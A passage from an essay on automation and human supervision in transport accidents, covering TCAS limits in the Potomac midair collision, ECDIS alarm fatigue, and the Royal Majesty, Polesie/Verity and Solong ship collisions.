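The jet's TCAS issued its traffic advisory when the jet was 448 feet above the surface and about one nautical mile from the helicopter, with the two closing at roughly 200 knots. At a greater height, TCAS would have followed with a resolution advisory (RA) if the threat had increased, but it suppresses all RAs below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. It also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud below 400 feet in a descent, which is about 50 feet lower than the jet was when its crew heard the advisory.

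Wagner's (2026) presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, describes these height limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limits, aircraft waiting to take off were triggering RAs in aircraft coming in to land. An unnecessary RA at that point could make a crew abandon a safe landing. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of these alerts, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits.

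Resolution advisories stop below 900 feet, which leaves a gap in protection where traffic is densest. On a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft is below that height for its last 2.8 nautical miles, or about 78 seconds at 130 knots. During that time the crew has only the traffic advisory. Under the airline's manual, pilots were not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and many of them did not know the cutoff height for resolution advisories.

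The advisory also came when the jet's pilots had little time to look. The captain was turning onto final approach while adjusting speed and descent, and the first officer was checking the instruments and watching an aircraft take off from runway 1. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the advisory. Investigators later had two of the airline's crews fly the approach in a simulator and told them to search for traffic for five seconds when the advisory sounded. One captain began searching, found himself too high and broke off the landing. He and his first officer both rated the workload 7 out of 10, which meant it was not tolerable, even though the simulator lacked the gusts of the accident night.

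### Separation by eyesight

Keeping the two aircraft apart depended on the helicopter's crew seeing the jet. Under visual separation, a pilot who reports another aircraft in sight can become responsible, instead of the controller, for staying clear of it, and no minimum distance then applies. Without visual separation, the controller would have had to keep these two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

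Visual separation was routine at Reagan National. A former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots to provide it "99% of the time" because of how the helicopter routes ran. Visual separation kept traffic moving, and a helicopter crew that did not report traffic in sight might have to wait. An Army instructor who was not on the accident flight told investigators that he had sometimes asked for visual separation before he could see the traffic, expecting to find it 15 to 20 seconds later. In November 2024, FAA auditors observed a controller telling arriving airliners that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopters had reported it. These practices could make a report of "traffic in sight" a formality.

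The correct aircraft was also hard to see. Night vision goggles like the crew's have a 40-degree field of view, and distant aircraft appear through them as points of light whose distance is hard to judge. About 33 seconds before the collision, the jet moved out of the instructor's view through his goggles when facing forward. To find it, he would have had to turn his head left, where he had little reason to expect a conflict.

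The jet's crew had even less chance of spotting the helicopter in time. When two aircraft are on a collision course, each looks almost motionless from the other, and the eye detects movement better than a stationary light. From the jet, the helicopter was a small object against the lights of Washington until about ten seconds before impact, when it appeared against the dark river. FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. On that estimate, even a pilot who spotted the helicopter as soon as it stood out from the lights would not have had time to avoid it.

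The NTSB concluded that the air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation without adequately considering these limits. It drew on a 1991 Australian review, *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle*, which found that a traffic alert makes a visual search about eight times as effective because the pilot knows where to look. Both Potomac crews received an alert, but neither got this benefit. The controller's first message led the helicopter's crew to look among several similar lights, and the jet's TCAS announced traffic without giving a direction.

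In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress, NTSB chair Homendy explains that visual separation had worked so often that the controller probably expected no conflict. This resembles automation complacency, except that he was relying on another person. He was also busy handling both airplanes and helicopters, with up to 12 aircraft on his frequencies and 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes before the collision. The tower had enough staff to split the work between two controllers, but the supervisor had kept the positions combined.

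The tower's collision warning alerted the controller 26 seconds before impact. About six seconds later, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and the answer appeared to confirm that they did. He did not issue the urgent safety alert that might have led either crew to take avoiding action. Controllers at the airport heard collision warnings often, including for aircraft that were already moving away from each other, and the system presented a minor conflict in the same way as an imminent collision. Investigators counted five activations in the last 18 minutes before the collision.

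There is little sign that the operators were inattentive in the ordinary sense. Homendy reports that the two flight crews and the controllers were probably not fatigued, and that no medical conditions had impaired them. The safeguards failed together because they depended on the same mistaken sighting. The controller trusted the instructor's report, and the jet's crew, who could hear the controller but not the helicopter, may have been reassured when he approved visual separation. Asking the instructor again added little protection because the second answer relied on the same wrong picture of the traffic.

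### Route design and the official cause

The helicopter was on Route 4, which passed beneath the approach to runway 33 and had a maximum altitude of 200 feet there. Many Army pilots wrongly believed that staying below the maximum would keep them clear of airliners. Even at 200 feet, the helicopter would have been only 78 feet below the altitude of the collision.

The helicopter's crew probably believed they were below the altitude limit. The instructor's pressure-based altimeter was likely reading about 100 feet too low because several permitted errors added up. Airflow from the rotor and the external fuel tanks contributed to the error, but ground checks with the rotor stopped could not reveal this. Army procedures also told crews to stay at least 100 feet above the ground, which left only 100 feet between that minimum and the limit. Army and FAA standards allowed pilots to stray up to 100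 feet above or below their intended altitude, even with a perfect altimeter. Of 523 helicopter flights analysed on the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025, 49 per cent exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's failures. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to regularly review the route and the available safety data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. In the same opening sentence, the NTSB also cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation to keep traffic flowing.

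The board also listed as causes the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's loss of awareness under a high workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter error. It named the limits of the warning equipment on both aircraft, an unsustainable rate of arrivals, and poor sharing of safety data as contributing factors. In 2023, the radar facility that fed aircraft to the tower had asked to reduce arrivals on runway 1 from 36 to 32 an hour in good weather. The tower's operations manager said district managers called the request "too political".

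This order of causes matters when we judge the people involved. The helicopter's crew failed to keep clear of the jet, but the route and the traffic system relied mainly on that crew's eyesight to prevent a collision, in conditions where eyesight was unreliable.

### What newer equipment would have changed

The jet broadcast its position through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its satellite position, altitude and speed at least once a second. ADS-B In receives this information and can show it to pilots and generate alerts. American rules have required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020, but did not require ADS-B In when the NTSB published its report.

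TCAS cannot measure the bearing of another aircraft precisely enough to work out which way it is heading, so pilots see a symbol with no direction of travel. ADS-B In can add an arrow for direction and a spoken location. In the NTSB's reconstruction, a suitable display in the jet would have announced traffic at 12 o'clock, low and three miles away, 59 seconds before the collision, and given a second alert 35 seconds before it. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out because its transponder settings were incorrect, but ground stations could still have relayed its radar position to the jet.

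The helicopter's crew carried tablets that could receive ADS-B traffic data. The tablets' software could have given an alert 48 seconds before impact, but the crew's helmets could not receive the alert's sound, and Army pilots did not normally look at the tablets while flying low on these routes.

Such warnings would have given both crews more time and shown them where to look, but pilots would still have had to decide what to do. ADS-B In does not issue RAs, and under FAA guidance, pilots should not use its display to depart from a clearance. The city lights would also have hidden the helicopter for most of the extra time. The jet's crew might have questioned the controller or abandoned the landing, but the simulation cannot show whether they would have.

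ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, combines ADS-B data with transponder replies, uses a statistical model to judge threats, and issues RAs. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xr, still in development, is for helicopters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident at least 100 times for each arrangement, varying the errors in the position data. It counted a near collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

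| Equipment in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa in the jet, with current height limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but no RA |
| TCAS in the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | Near-collision risk falls by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | Near-collision risk falls by more than 90% |
| Developmental ACAS Xr in the helicopter, with the jet's TCAS limits unchanged | Near-collision risk falls by more than 50% |

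Much of the benefit comes from allowing RAs at lower heights, since ACAS Xa with the present limits would still have given the jet's crew no instruction. The helicopter result is notable because it required no change to the jet's height limits. That result might improve further, because the draft version of ACAS Xr stops issuing alerts below 200 feet and so could not respond in some of the runs.

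The simulated pilots obeyed every RA, starting five seconds after the first one. The European radar study suggests that real crews would do worse, especially when told to climb, as a jet at 448 feet probably would have been. The 90 per cent reduction is therefore closer to a best case for this encounter than to what airlines should expect. The simulations also do not show how many unnecessary RAs the lower limits would cause at busy airports. Separate FAA studies found that ACAS Xa produced 65 per cent fewer alerts overall than TCAS, which may make lower limits more practical.

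### Recommendations and the response

The final report contains 50 new recommendations: 33 to the FAA, eight to the Army, five to the military's aviation policy board, two to the Department of Transportation, and one each to that department's inspector general and the standards body RTCA. This count excludes two urgent recommendations from March 2025. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings, which are conclusions about the accident rather than requests for action.

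The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. In March 2025, it removed the section of Route 4 between Hains Point and the Wilson Bridge from its charts, and stopped using runway 33 and three other runway directions during certain helicopter operations. The NTSB judged that these steps went further than its first urgent recommendation. The FAA had also reduced arrivals on runway 1 to 30 an hour in good weather, fewer than the radar facility had requested in 2023. These changes keep aircraft apart without requiring a pilot to identify the right aircraft by its lights at night.

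Improving the warnings will take longer. The NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In with audible alerts wherever it already requires ADS-B Out, and to require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing ones that must carry TCAS. It also asked for ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports. It asked the FAA to evaluate lowering the height limits, and to require the lower limits only if they prove safe. The NTSB also wanted the tower's conflict alerts to show how serious a conflict is.

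When the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, no aircraft in service used ACAS Xa, although its technical standard dated from 2018. European regulators did not recognise that standard until March 2025, and before then Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for European airspace. No ACAS Xa hardware was available for the CRJ700, and the standard for ACAS Xr was still a draft.

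## Radar and chart alarms on ships

An airline crew that receives a resolution advisory has about 30 seconds to avoid a collision. Ships move so slowly that their equipment can show a likely collision 45 minutes ahead. The watchkeeper, the officer responsible for navigation and lookout, has time to check the situation and call the captain. If Bainbridge was right that people solve problems well when they have time, a ship's bridge should suit a human supervisor better than a cockpit does.

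### How radar predicts a collision

A ship's radar measures the distance and bearing of anything that returns an echo. An automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) tracks selected echoes over successive sweeps and calculates how each one is moving relative to the ship. It then calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the shortest distance the ship and the tracked object would reach if neither changed course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA). The watchkeeper can set an alarm to sound when both CPA and TCPA fall below chosen limits.

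Suppose the other ship is *x* nautical miles east and *y* nautical miles north of the watchkeeper's own. Subtracting the own ship's velocity from the other's gives the relative velocity, *u* knots eastward and *w* knots northward. Then:

*t* = −(*xu* + *yw*) / (*u*² + *w*²)

*d* = |*xw* − *yu*| / √(*u*² + *w*²)

Here *t* is the TCPA in hours and *d* is the CPA in nautical miles. West and south are negative, and a negative *t* means the ships are already moving apart.

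This example uses an encounter from the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's (MAIB's) *Report on the investigation of the collision between the bulk carrier Polesie* (2026). At 04:43 on 24 October 2023, the Polesie was heading almost due west (273°) at 11 knots off the German coast. A smaller cargo ship, the Verity, was 2.46 nautical miles to the southwest, on a bearing of 224°, and heading north-northwest (335°) at 8.3 knots. This gives *x* = −1.71, *y* = −1.77, *u* = 7.48 and *w* = 6.95. The TCPA is therefore 0.241 hours, or 14.4 minutes, and the CPA is 0.13 nautical miles, or about 250 metres. The Polesie's equipment showed a CPA of 0.11 nautical miles in 14 minutes 42 seconds.

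The Polesie was 190 metres long, so the predicted pass was barely a miss, and it was within the likely error of the prediction. At that range, an error of one degree in the bearing moves the predicted pass by about 80 metres, and an error of about three degrees would make it a direct hit. Under a simpler test in the collision regulations, a risk of collision exists if the other ship's compass bearing does not appreciably change. Between 04:10 and 04:46, the Verity's bearing from the Polesie changed by only three degrees.

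Like TCAS, the calculation does not account for intentions. Under its passage plan, the Polesie was due to turn left at a waypoint less than two minutes later, but the prediction extended its current course.

Ships also broadcast their name, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). AIS can show a ship that radar cannot detect, but it relies on the data that the other ship sends. The Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS) shows the ship's position from satellite navigation on a digital chart, often with radar and AIS contacts on top. It also sounds alarms, for instance when the ship is approaching shallow water or leaving its planned route.

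None of this equipment replaces the lookout. Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires every vessel to keep one at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions. An officer can therefore break the rule by watching only the screen or by ignoring a working radar while looking out of the window.

Unlike TCAS, the equipment also does not choose a manoeuvre or coordinate one with the other ship. The regulations assign each ship a role, and the officers have to carry it out. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its right must keep clear, and the other must at first hold its course and speed. Each officer has to recognise the situation and trust that the other has recognised it too. The regulations set no minimum passing distance, but MAIB derived a rough standard for open water from court judgments. The ship that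 has to keep clear should act at least 12 minutes before the expected collision and pass at least one nautical mile ahead of the other ship or half a mile behind it.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A radar prediction needs only the relative movement of two ships, but a chart display is useless if the ship's own position is wrong. Such an error can last a long time, as it did on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The ship's autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver, and soon after departure the cable to the GPS antenna came loose.

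The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, using only heading and speed and ignoring sideways movement caused by wind and current. The autopilot followed these estimates while the ship drifted slowly west of its route. On the night of 10 June, it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers believed they were. Nobody was injured. The NTSB found that several cues could have revealed the error.

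| Cue | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| The GPS receiver sounded an alarm when it lost its signal | The alarm was very brief |
| The receiver's display showed that it was using dead reckoning | The letters were small, and the officers read the coordinates without noticing them |
| The autopilot checked the GPS position against its own estimate | Both were now dead reckoning from the same heading and speed, so they agreed |
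| A separate radio navigation receiver, Loran-C, showed the true position | The officers treated it as a backup and did not compare the two |
| The echo sounder could warn of shallow water | Its alarm depth was zero, so it stayed silent |
| A buoy appeared on radar where the officers expected one | It was a different buoy, and the chief officer did not confirm it by eye |
| The next buoy on the route did not appear | The second officer had not seen it but told the captain that he had |
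| Lookouts reported unexpected lights, and later blue and white water ahead | The second officer did not change course |

The autopilot's check failed because the two positions it compared relied on the same faulty source. Loran-C was independent of that source, but it could help only if somebody looked at it. The lookouts did their job, but the officer who received their reports trusted the plotted position more. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the design of the bridge system and the company's failure to train officers in it.

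This fits the narrow definition of automation complacency, although the officers had little reason to suspect a fault. Their GPS had been right on voyage after voyage, and each manual check that agreed with it would have seemed like wasted effort.

### Why officers silence chart alarms

Modern ECDIS warns the officer when it loses satellite positioning or the position becomes less accurate. Officers have to hear the warning and take it seriously, but a run of groundings since 2008 suggested that they often ignored ECDIS alarms. In one, the cargo ship Muros ran aground on a sandbank off eastern England. gCaptain (2017) quotes investigators as finding that the crew had "overlooked, disabled or ignored" the safeguards meant to prevent it. West P&I's *The use of ECDIS Alarms* describes another case, on the CSL Thames, where somebody had disconnected the audible alarm and the officers did not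 know it was supposed to sound.

To find out whether such cases were typical, MAIB worked with the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB). Their *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) is based on interviews with 155 ECDIS users and observations of them at work on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018. The study can explain why officers behave as they do, but it was not designed to measure how often they do so. The heads of the two agencies nevertheless said, in MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, that false alarms had eroded confidence and that most operators disabled or ignored alarms.

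Part of the problem is how the system defines safe water. The officer selects a safety contour, a depth line that the ship should not cross, but can choose only from the lines on the chart. If a ship needs 12 metres of water and the chart has lines at 10 and 20 metres, the officer must use the 20-metre line, and the alarm may sound in water up to eight metres deeper than the ship needs. Some isolated dangers also trigger alarms whatever the officer selects. Company rules often prescribe the settings, the menus are complicated, and many officers were reluctant to change a value because they were unsure what else it would affect.

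These nuisance alerts are most frequent in narrow channels, where a pilot is usually aboard and everyone is already looking out of the window. Officers responded by turning the alarms off or acknowledging them without checking, which may be reasonable in a channel. But DMAIB notes that accidents have occurred on coastal and open-water passages, where a single officer may not be looking at the display and an audible alarm matters most. Alarms are also less frequent there, so the investigators found it hard to understand why officers still disabled or ignored them. Habit may be part of the reason, since officers who learn to disregard alarms in port approaches may keep doing so at sea.

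Other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. In a 2019 survey by the Shipowners' Club, a marine insurer, 45 per cent of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating them, as did 60 per cent of third officers, the most junior rank listed. A study of 40 million alarms from all parts of the ship, including the engine room, found that fewer than half of the vessels stayed below a recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that some cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, or one every 33 seconds. On ships that leave the engine room unattended, alarms disrupted 63 per cent of rest periods, so a poor alarm system can also tire the crew who must respond to it.

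Interviewees also showed the kind of trust that had misled the Royal Majesty's officers. They valued ECDIS most for continuously showing their position. Independent checks seldom found a discrepancy, so some users saw them as a counterproductive chore. Only those who had experienced a failure fully appreciated the reason for the checks. Few had trained for a failure, and although some ships held drills, these were mostly discussions around a table because captains did not want to disconnect the GPS at sea.

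Officers on many ships can already make a better check of the ship's position by laying the radar picture over the chart. The radar echo of a coastline should match the charted one, so a position error of several miles would be obvious when land is in range. This takes far less work than plotting bearings by hand, but DMAIB found that port inspectors did not always accept it as a valid check.

Officers may also hear an alarm without understanding it. *From Paper to Digital*, a review of research on ECDIS, describes an analysis of 25 groundings. In 22 of them, the officers had perceived information about their situation but had not worked out what it meant. More recently, ADMIRALTY (2026), reporting an analysis by the insurer NorthStandard, listed misunderstood and wrongly configured alarm settings among the recurring faults.

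### The Verity and the Polesie

The Royal Majesty's officers believed false information. In the encounter in the example above, accurate information was available for 45 minutes, but neither ship took effective action. The Polesie hit the Verity at 04:55. The Verity sank within about five minutes, and five of its seven crew died.

The Verity had the Polesie on its right and therefore had to keep clear. The table gives the main events from MAIB's reconstruction.

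| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:10 | AIS data on the Polesie predicts a pass at 0.15 nautical miles in 45 minutes |
| 04:44:30 | The Polesie passes its waypoint without making the planned left turn |
| 04:46 | The 12-minute mark for action by the Verity passes |
| 04:48:48 | The Polesie begins turning left in small autopilot steps |
| 04:50:09 | A shore traffic centre calls the Verity, which is less than 1.3 nautical miles from the Polesie |
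| 04:51:15 | The Verity's officer agrees to turn right and pass behind the Polesie |
| 04:52:26 | The Verity begins to turn right |
| 04:52:37 | The Polesie's officer selects the Verity on the radar display |
| 04:52:55 | The Polesie begins turning further left |
| 04:54 | The shore supervisor orders the Polesie to turn right |
| 04:54:18 | The Polesie's officer puts the rudder hard right |
| 04:55:28 | Collision |

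No closest-point-of-approach alarm was active on either of the Polesie's radars, and its officer was tracking only a passenger ship that followed behind. The captain's standing orders said to call him if another ship's position remained unchanged, preferably while it was still more than five nautical miles away, but the officer did not call him until after the collision. The shore centre's equipment could also sound an alarm when it predicted that ships would pass within half a nautical mile of each other. Staff had muted the sound because small vessels set it off so often, so the warning appeared only on the screen.

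A louder alarm might have alerted the Polesie's officer, but the Verity's officer already knew about the other ship. When the shore centre called, he said he would keep his course and speed. He apparently expected the Polesie to make its planned left turn and pass behind him. MAIB calculated that if the Polesie had made the turn, the Verity could have passed 0.7 nautical miles ahead of it, which was still too close by the standard the courts have used. The German waterways authority, which runs the shore centre, said small ships in the area often give way late because they need little room and do not want to leave their course. For officers on such ships, close passes may have become normal, as harmless Level Off instructions have for some pilots.

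The shore centre tried to coordinate the ships by voice, which TCAS saves pilots from having to do. Each ship could hear the centre on the radio channel but not the other ship, so an assistant had to relay the Verity's intentions. The two conversations took almost two of the five minutes that remained. The Polesie was already turning during them, but in steps so small that the assistant probably did not notice. That turn cut the predicted miss distance from 245 metres to 86. The Polesie's officer then said he would come slightly to the right, but less than a minute later he turned further left.

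The German authority and MAIB disagree about the final order from the shore. The authority says its staff acted properly, because the regulations tell a ship in the Polesie's position not to turn left towards a ship on its left. MAIB replies that this restriction no longer applied, since the Verity could not avoid the collision alone and the Polesie was free to do whatever would work best. According to MAIB's reconstruction, the ships would have missed each other if the Polesie had kept turning left, though possibly by less than 100 metres. The officer apparently felt compelled to obey, as the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the controller at Überlingen. In both cases, someone on the ground gave an urgent instruction based on outdated or incomplete information.

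Nobody knows what either officer was thinking. The Verity's officer died, and his ship was too small to be required to carry a voyage data recorder. The Polesie's officer and the shore staff gave investigators little beyond their first accounts. Andrew Moll, the UK's chief inspector of marine accidents, called the loss "wholly avoidable" in MAIB's *Polesie/Verity report published*.

### Rethinking the watchkeeper

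Moll had already drawn a broader conclusion in MAIB's annual report of July 2025, where he wrote that this collision and others, including the Solong's, showed a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age". All At Sea's *MAIB Publishes Annual Report 2024* quotes his reason, that "humans do not make good monitors" and will find something else to do if they have too little stimulation. According to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025), he added that people can also be reluctant to use the functions that would alert them to danger, and MAIB plans to examine this in future investigations.

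His first point matches the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, but the collision between the Verity and the Polesie is a weak example of it. The final report, published seven months later, does not show that either officer was bored or occupied with something else. It criticises the Polesie's officer for monitoring traffic passively, and both officers for accepting a pass that was too close. Accepting that pass was an error of judgement that a more alert officer with the same idea of a safe distance could also make.

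A rethink could also keep watchkeepers and improve manning and alarms, which could address many of the failures in these cases, perhaps sooner than replacing watchkeepers would. The Polesie's seamen were formally assigned lookout duties, but after port calls they often cleaned holds and handled cargo instead, leaving the officer alone on the bridge. The shore centre was one assistant short that night. Maritime Journal's *Fatigue, collisions and understaffed crews* describes the same annual report as a warning about tired and overstretched crews as well as poor watchkeeping. MAIB recommended that both shipping companies reinforce the requirement for an extra lookout at night.

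Another person on the bridge helps only if the officer acts on that person's reports, and the Royal Majesty's second officer did not. An extra lookout would probably have been more useful on the Polesie, where a seaman could have pointed out the Verity's lights or taken the wheel while the officer watched the other ship.

The ECDIS study argues that blaming officers is unlikely to work if the cause lies in the design. DMAIB suggests fewer alerts, a clear ranking by urgency, and automatic checks of the ship's position against several independent sources. An automatic comparison with a working Loran-C receiver would have exposed the Royal Majesty's error without anyone having to check. Collision alarms are harder to improve. Limits of half a nautical mile and 12 minutes would have triggered an alarm on the Polesie at about 04:46, while there was still time for a large, obvious turn. But in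 busy waters where ships routinely pass that close, the same limits would produce the kind of constant alarms that led the shore centre to mute its own.

Neither the accident reports nor the ECDIS study compares accident rates under different crew sizes or alarm designs, so it is unclear how much changing either would reduce accidents. Some changes do not need such evidence, such as ensuring that ships can hear each other's replies on channels like the one used that night. The international body that sets guidance for shore traffic centres now specifies this, and the German authority plans a new system that would allow it, on a timetable from 2028 to 2034.

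## The Solong collision of 2025

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong ran into the port side of the tanker Stena Immaculate at about 16 knots. The officers of the Verity and the Polesie each had to guess what the other ship would do, but the Solong's crew did not, because the tanker was at anchor. It had been off the Humber estuary in eastern England for about 15 hours, with 23 people and more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel aboard. The fuel caught fire, both crews took to their lifeboats, and Mark Pernia, a seaman at the Solong's bow, died.

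In February 2026 a jury convicted the Solong's captain, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. To set the sentence, the trial judge then had to decide what had happened on the bridge. His two rulings in *R v Vladimir Motin* (Baker, 2026) cover the captain's conduct in much more detail than MAIB's four-page *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025), which warns that new evidence may change its account. MAIB's *current investigations* page still carried the interim report in December 2025, and the branch does not appear to have published a final report since.

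### Minutes and miles

The Solong was sailing from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam, along a route it had used before. Its captain went to bed shortly before 23:00 and returned at 07:00 UK time to take over the watch alone. The ship had been on a heading of about 150 degrees since 01:30, apart from one slight deviation, and stayed on it until the collision at 09:47.

The table counts back from the impact. Where the rulings give no distance, it assumes a steady 16 knots.

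| Minutes before impact | Nautical miles from the tanker | Event | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 12.5 | The captain stops keeping a proper lookout | Judge's finding of what probably happened |
| 37 | 10 | The tanker first appears on the Solong's radar | Judge's ruling |
| 30 | 8 | The captain identifies a risk of collision | Captain |
| 12 | 3 | He is watching the tanker by eye | Captain |
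| 4 | 1 | He tries to switch from autopilot to manual steering | Captain |
| Just under 2 | 0.5 | He believes he has no steering | Captain |
| 0 | 0 | The Solong hits the tanker at about 16 knots | Undisputed |

For most of that time, a small turn would have been enough. If a ship turns by an angle *θ* when a stationary obstacle is *r* miles dead ahead, it passes the obstacle at a distance of *r* sin *θ*. To pass half a nautical mile clear, the Solong needed a turn of about 4 degrees at eight miles, 10 degrees at three miles and 30 degrees at one mile. These figures leave out the time the ship takes to turn and the eight other vessels anchored in the area.

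Radar mattered more than usual that morning because visibility in the area was patchy, which MAIB puts at between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. At 16 knots, a watchkeeper relying on eyesight alone would have seen the tanker about one to seven and a half minutes before hitting it. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Solong's captain told the court that he did not need one because visibility was good, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Boxship Solong Convicted of Manslaughter for Deadly Allision* (2026).

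### Three accounts of the watch

Prosecutors mainly argued that the captain had not kept a proper watch and had made up a story to hide it. They told the jury that everything on the ship was working except its captain. They also argued that even if his story were true and he had seen the tanker, he had more than half an hour to act but waited until it was a mile away, and then did not slow down, call for help or sound an alarm.

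The captain said he had been watching all along. He had first taken the tanker for a slow-moving ship, and planned to turn when it was about a mile off. He then pressed the wrong button, which left the autopilot engaged, a mistake he blamed on new stickers beside the steering controls. When the Solong did not respond, he remembered a steering fault on a sister ship, assumed the Solong had the same fault, and tried to reset the steering gear. In the last half mile, he said, he was thinking about how to avoid hitting the tanker's crew quarters.

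Baker did not believe Motin. The controls had one button for autopilot and another below it for manual steering. The original lettering had worn away, so the ship's other captain had labelled them with stickers of a robot's head and a ship's wheel. He had explained the stickers to Motin in April 2024, and Motin had since sailed with them for about seven months without difficulty. The judge also thought that anyone who had watched the tanker carefully from three miles away would have realised it was at anchor.

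He gave weight to what the captain did afterwards. For a full minute after the impact, Motin did nothing except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overload. He told none of his crew that he had lost steering, and he described the collision to his chief engineer as though he had noticed the tanker only at the last moment. An independent master mariner told the court that Motin must have either ignored a collision he knew was coming or been so completely distracted that he did not know.

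The judge concluded that the captain had probably kept no proper lookout from about 10:00 ship's time, 47 minutes before the collision, and had probably never identified the danger. The jury's verdict did not settle this, because the captain would have been grossly negligent either way. The judge said that none of the reasons for his conclusion was proof on its own.

The captain would have faced a longer sentence if the judge had believed him. If he had known that the tanker was ahead and kept going at full speed without warning anyone, he would have been reckless with the lives of two crews. The judge found it hard to imagine anyone choosing that over a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre that puts the engine into reverse. Half a nautical mile is 926 metres, and the captain had told police in one interview that the ship could stop in 600. He could also have sounded the general alarm, and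 the judge was satisfied that this would have saved Pernia.

The judge's version is easier to believe than the captain's because it requires only one prolonged failure. In the captain's account, he pressed the wrong button, fixed on the wrong explanation, forgot the throttle and the alarm, and then said nothing about the steering to the people who had just escaped with him. The first two errors are plausible on their own. The judge acknowledged that people make such mistakes with familiar equipment, and he noted that the experts at the trial were mariners without specific expertise in behavioural science.

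The remedy depends on which account is right. If the captain noticed and understood the danger but could not get control of the ship, as he said, the remedy would be clearer controls and more practice with them. Better labels would not have helped if, as the judge concluded, nobody got as far as a takeover because the captain did not know that he needed to steer.

### What a watch alarm can detect

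A bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) is a timer that the watchkeeper must keep resetting, for instance by pressing a button. If nobody resets it in time, it sounds an alarm to rouse the watchkeeper or bring someone else. The system does not monitor the traffic, the radar or the ship's course.

The interval determines how far a ship can travel before anyone learns that the watchkeeper has stopped responding. The Maritime Executive's account of the prosecution case gives it as 30 minutes, but neither of the judge's rulings confirms this figure. At 16 knots, a ship covers eight nautical miles in that time. If a captain pressed the button just as the tanker appeared on radar and then fell asleep, the alarm would sound about seven minutes before the collision, with the tanker less than two miles away. If he pressed it ten minutes later, the ship would hit the tanker before the alarm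 sounded. With a ten-minute interval, the alarm would sound in time in both cases.

Either interval would be less effective with a captain who was awake. Motin denied falling asleep or leaving the bridge, both sides at the trial agreed that he was there, and the judge did not find that he had slept. The chief engineer and the cook were also on the bridge for 20 to 30 minutes of the watch, and the judge thought that the lapse lasted through their visit and continued after they left. Any of the three could have reset a timer. The seaman who stayed in the Hafnia Nile's wheelhouse while the second mate worked behind the curtain could presumably have done so too.

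A reset therefore proves only that somebody is awake and close to the button, not where they are looking or what they have understood. Bainbridge's operators could similarly write down readings without taking them in. The interruption might still help if the captain happened to glance at the radar while walking over to the button. A 30-minute timer would have offered one or two such chances while the tanker was on the screen, and a ten-minute timer three or four. Nobody knows how many of them a distracted captain would have taken, and a person who resets a timer many times a day may learn to do it without looking up.

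The Solong's captain routinely sailed with the system off, which he knew breached the international convention on safety at sea. Baker called him "a serious accident waiting to happen", but expressly made no finding that a working alarm would have prevented this collision, saying that such a claim would be speculative. Readers of press accounts that mention the disabled alarm alongside the death may infer that one led to the other, but the court did not draw that conclusion.

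The disabled alarm shows a weakness in the arrangement, because the captain decided whether to use the device that was supposed to check on him, and both could fail together. Andrew Moll's complaint that watchkeepers are reluctant to use alert functions applies fairly strongly here, since this watchkeeper was also the highest authority on the ship. A system that the person on watch could not switch off, or that notified the shipowner when somebody did, would reduce this risk.

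A watch alarm detects inactivity, so it is better suited to a case like that of the BBC Marmara, a cargo ship whose watchkeeper fell asleep. The safeguards had been removed on that ship too.

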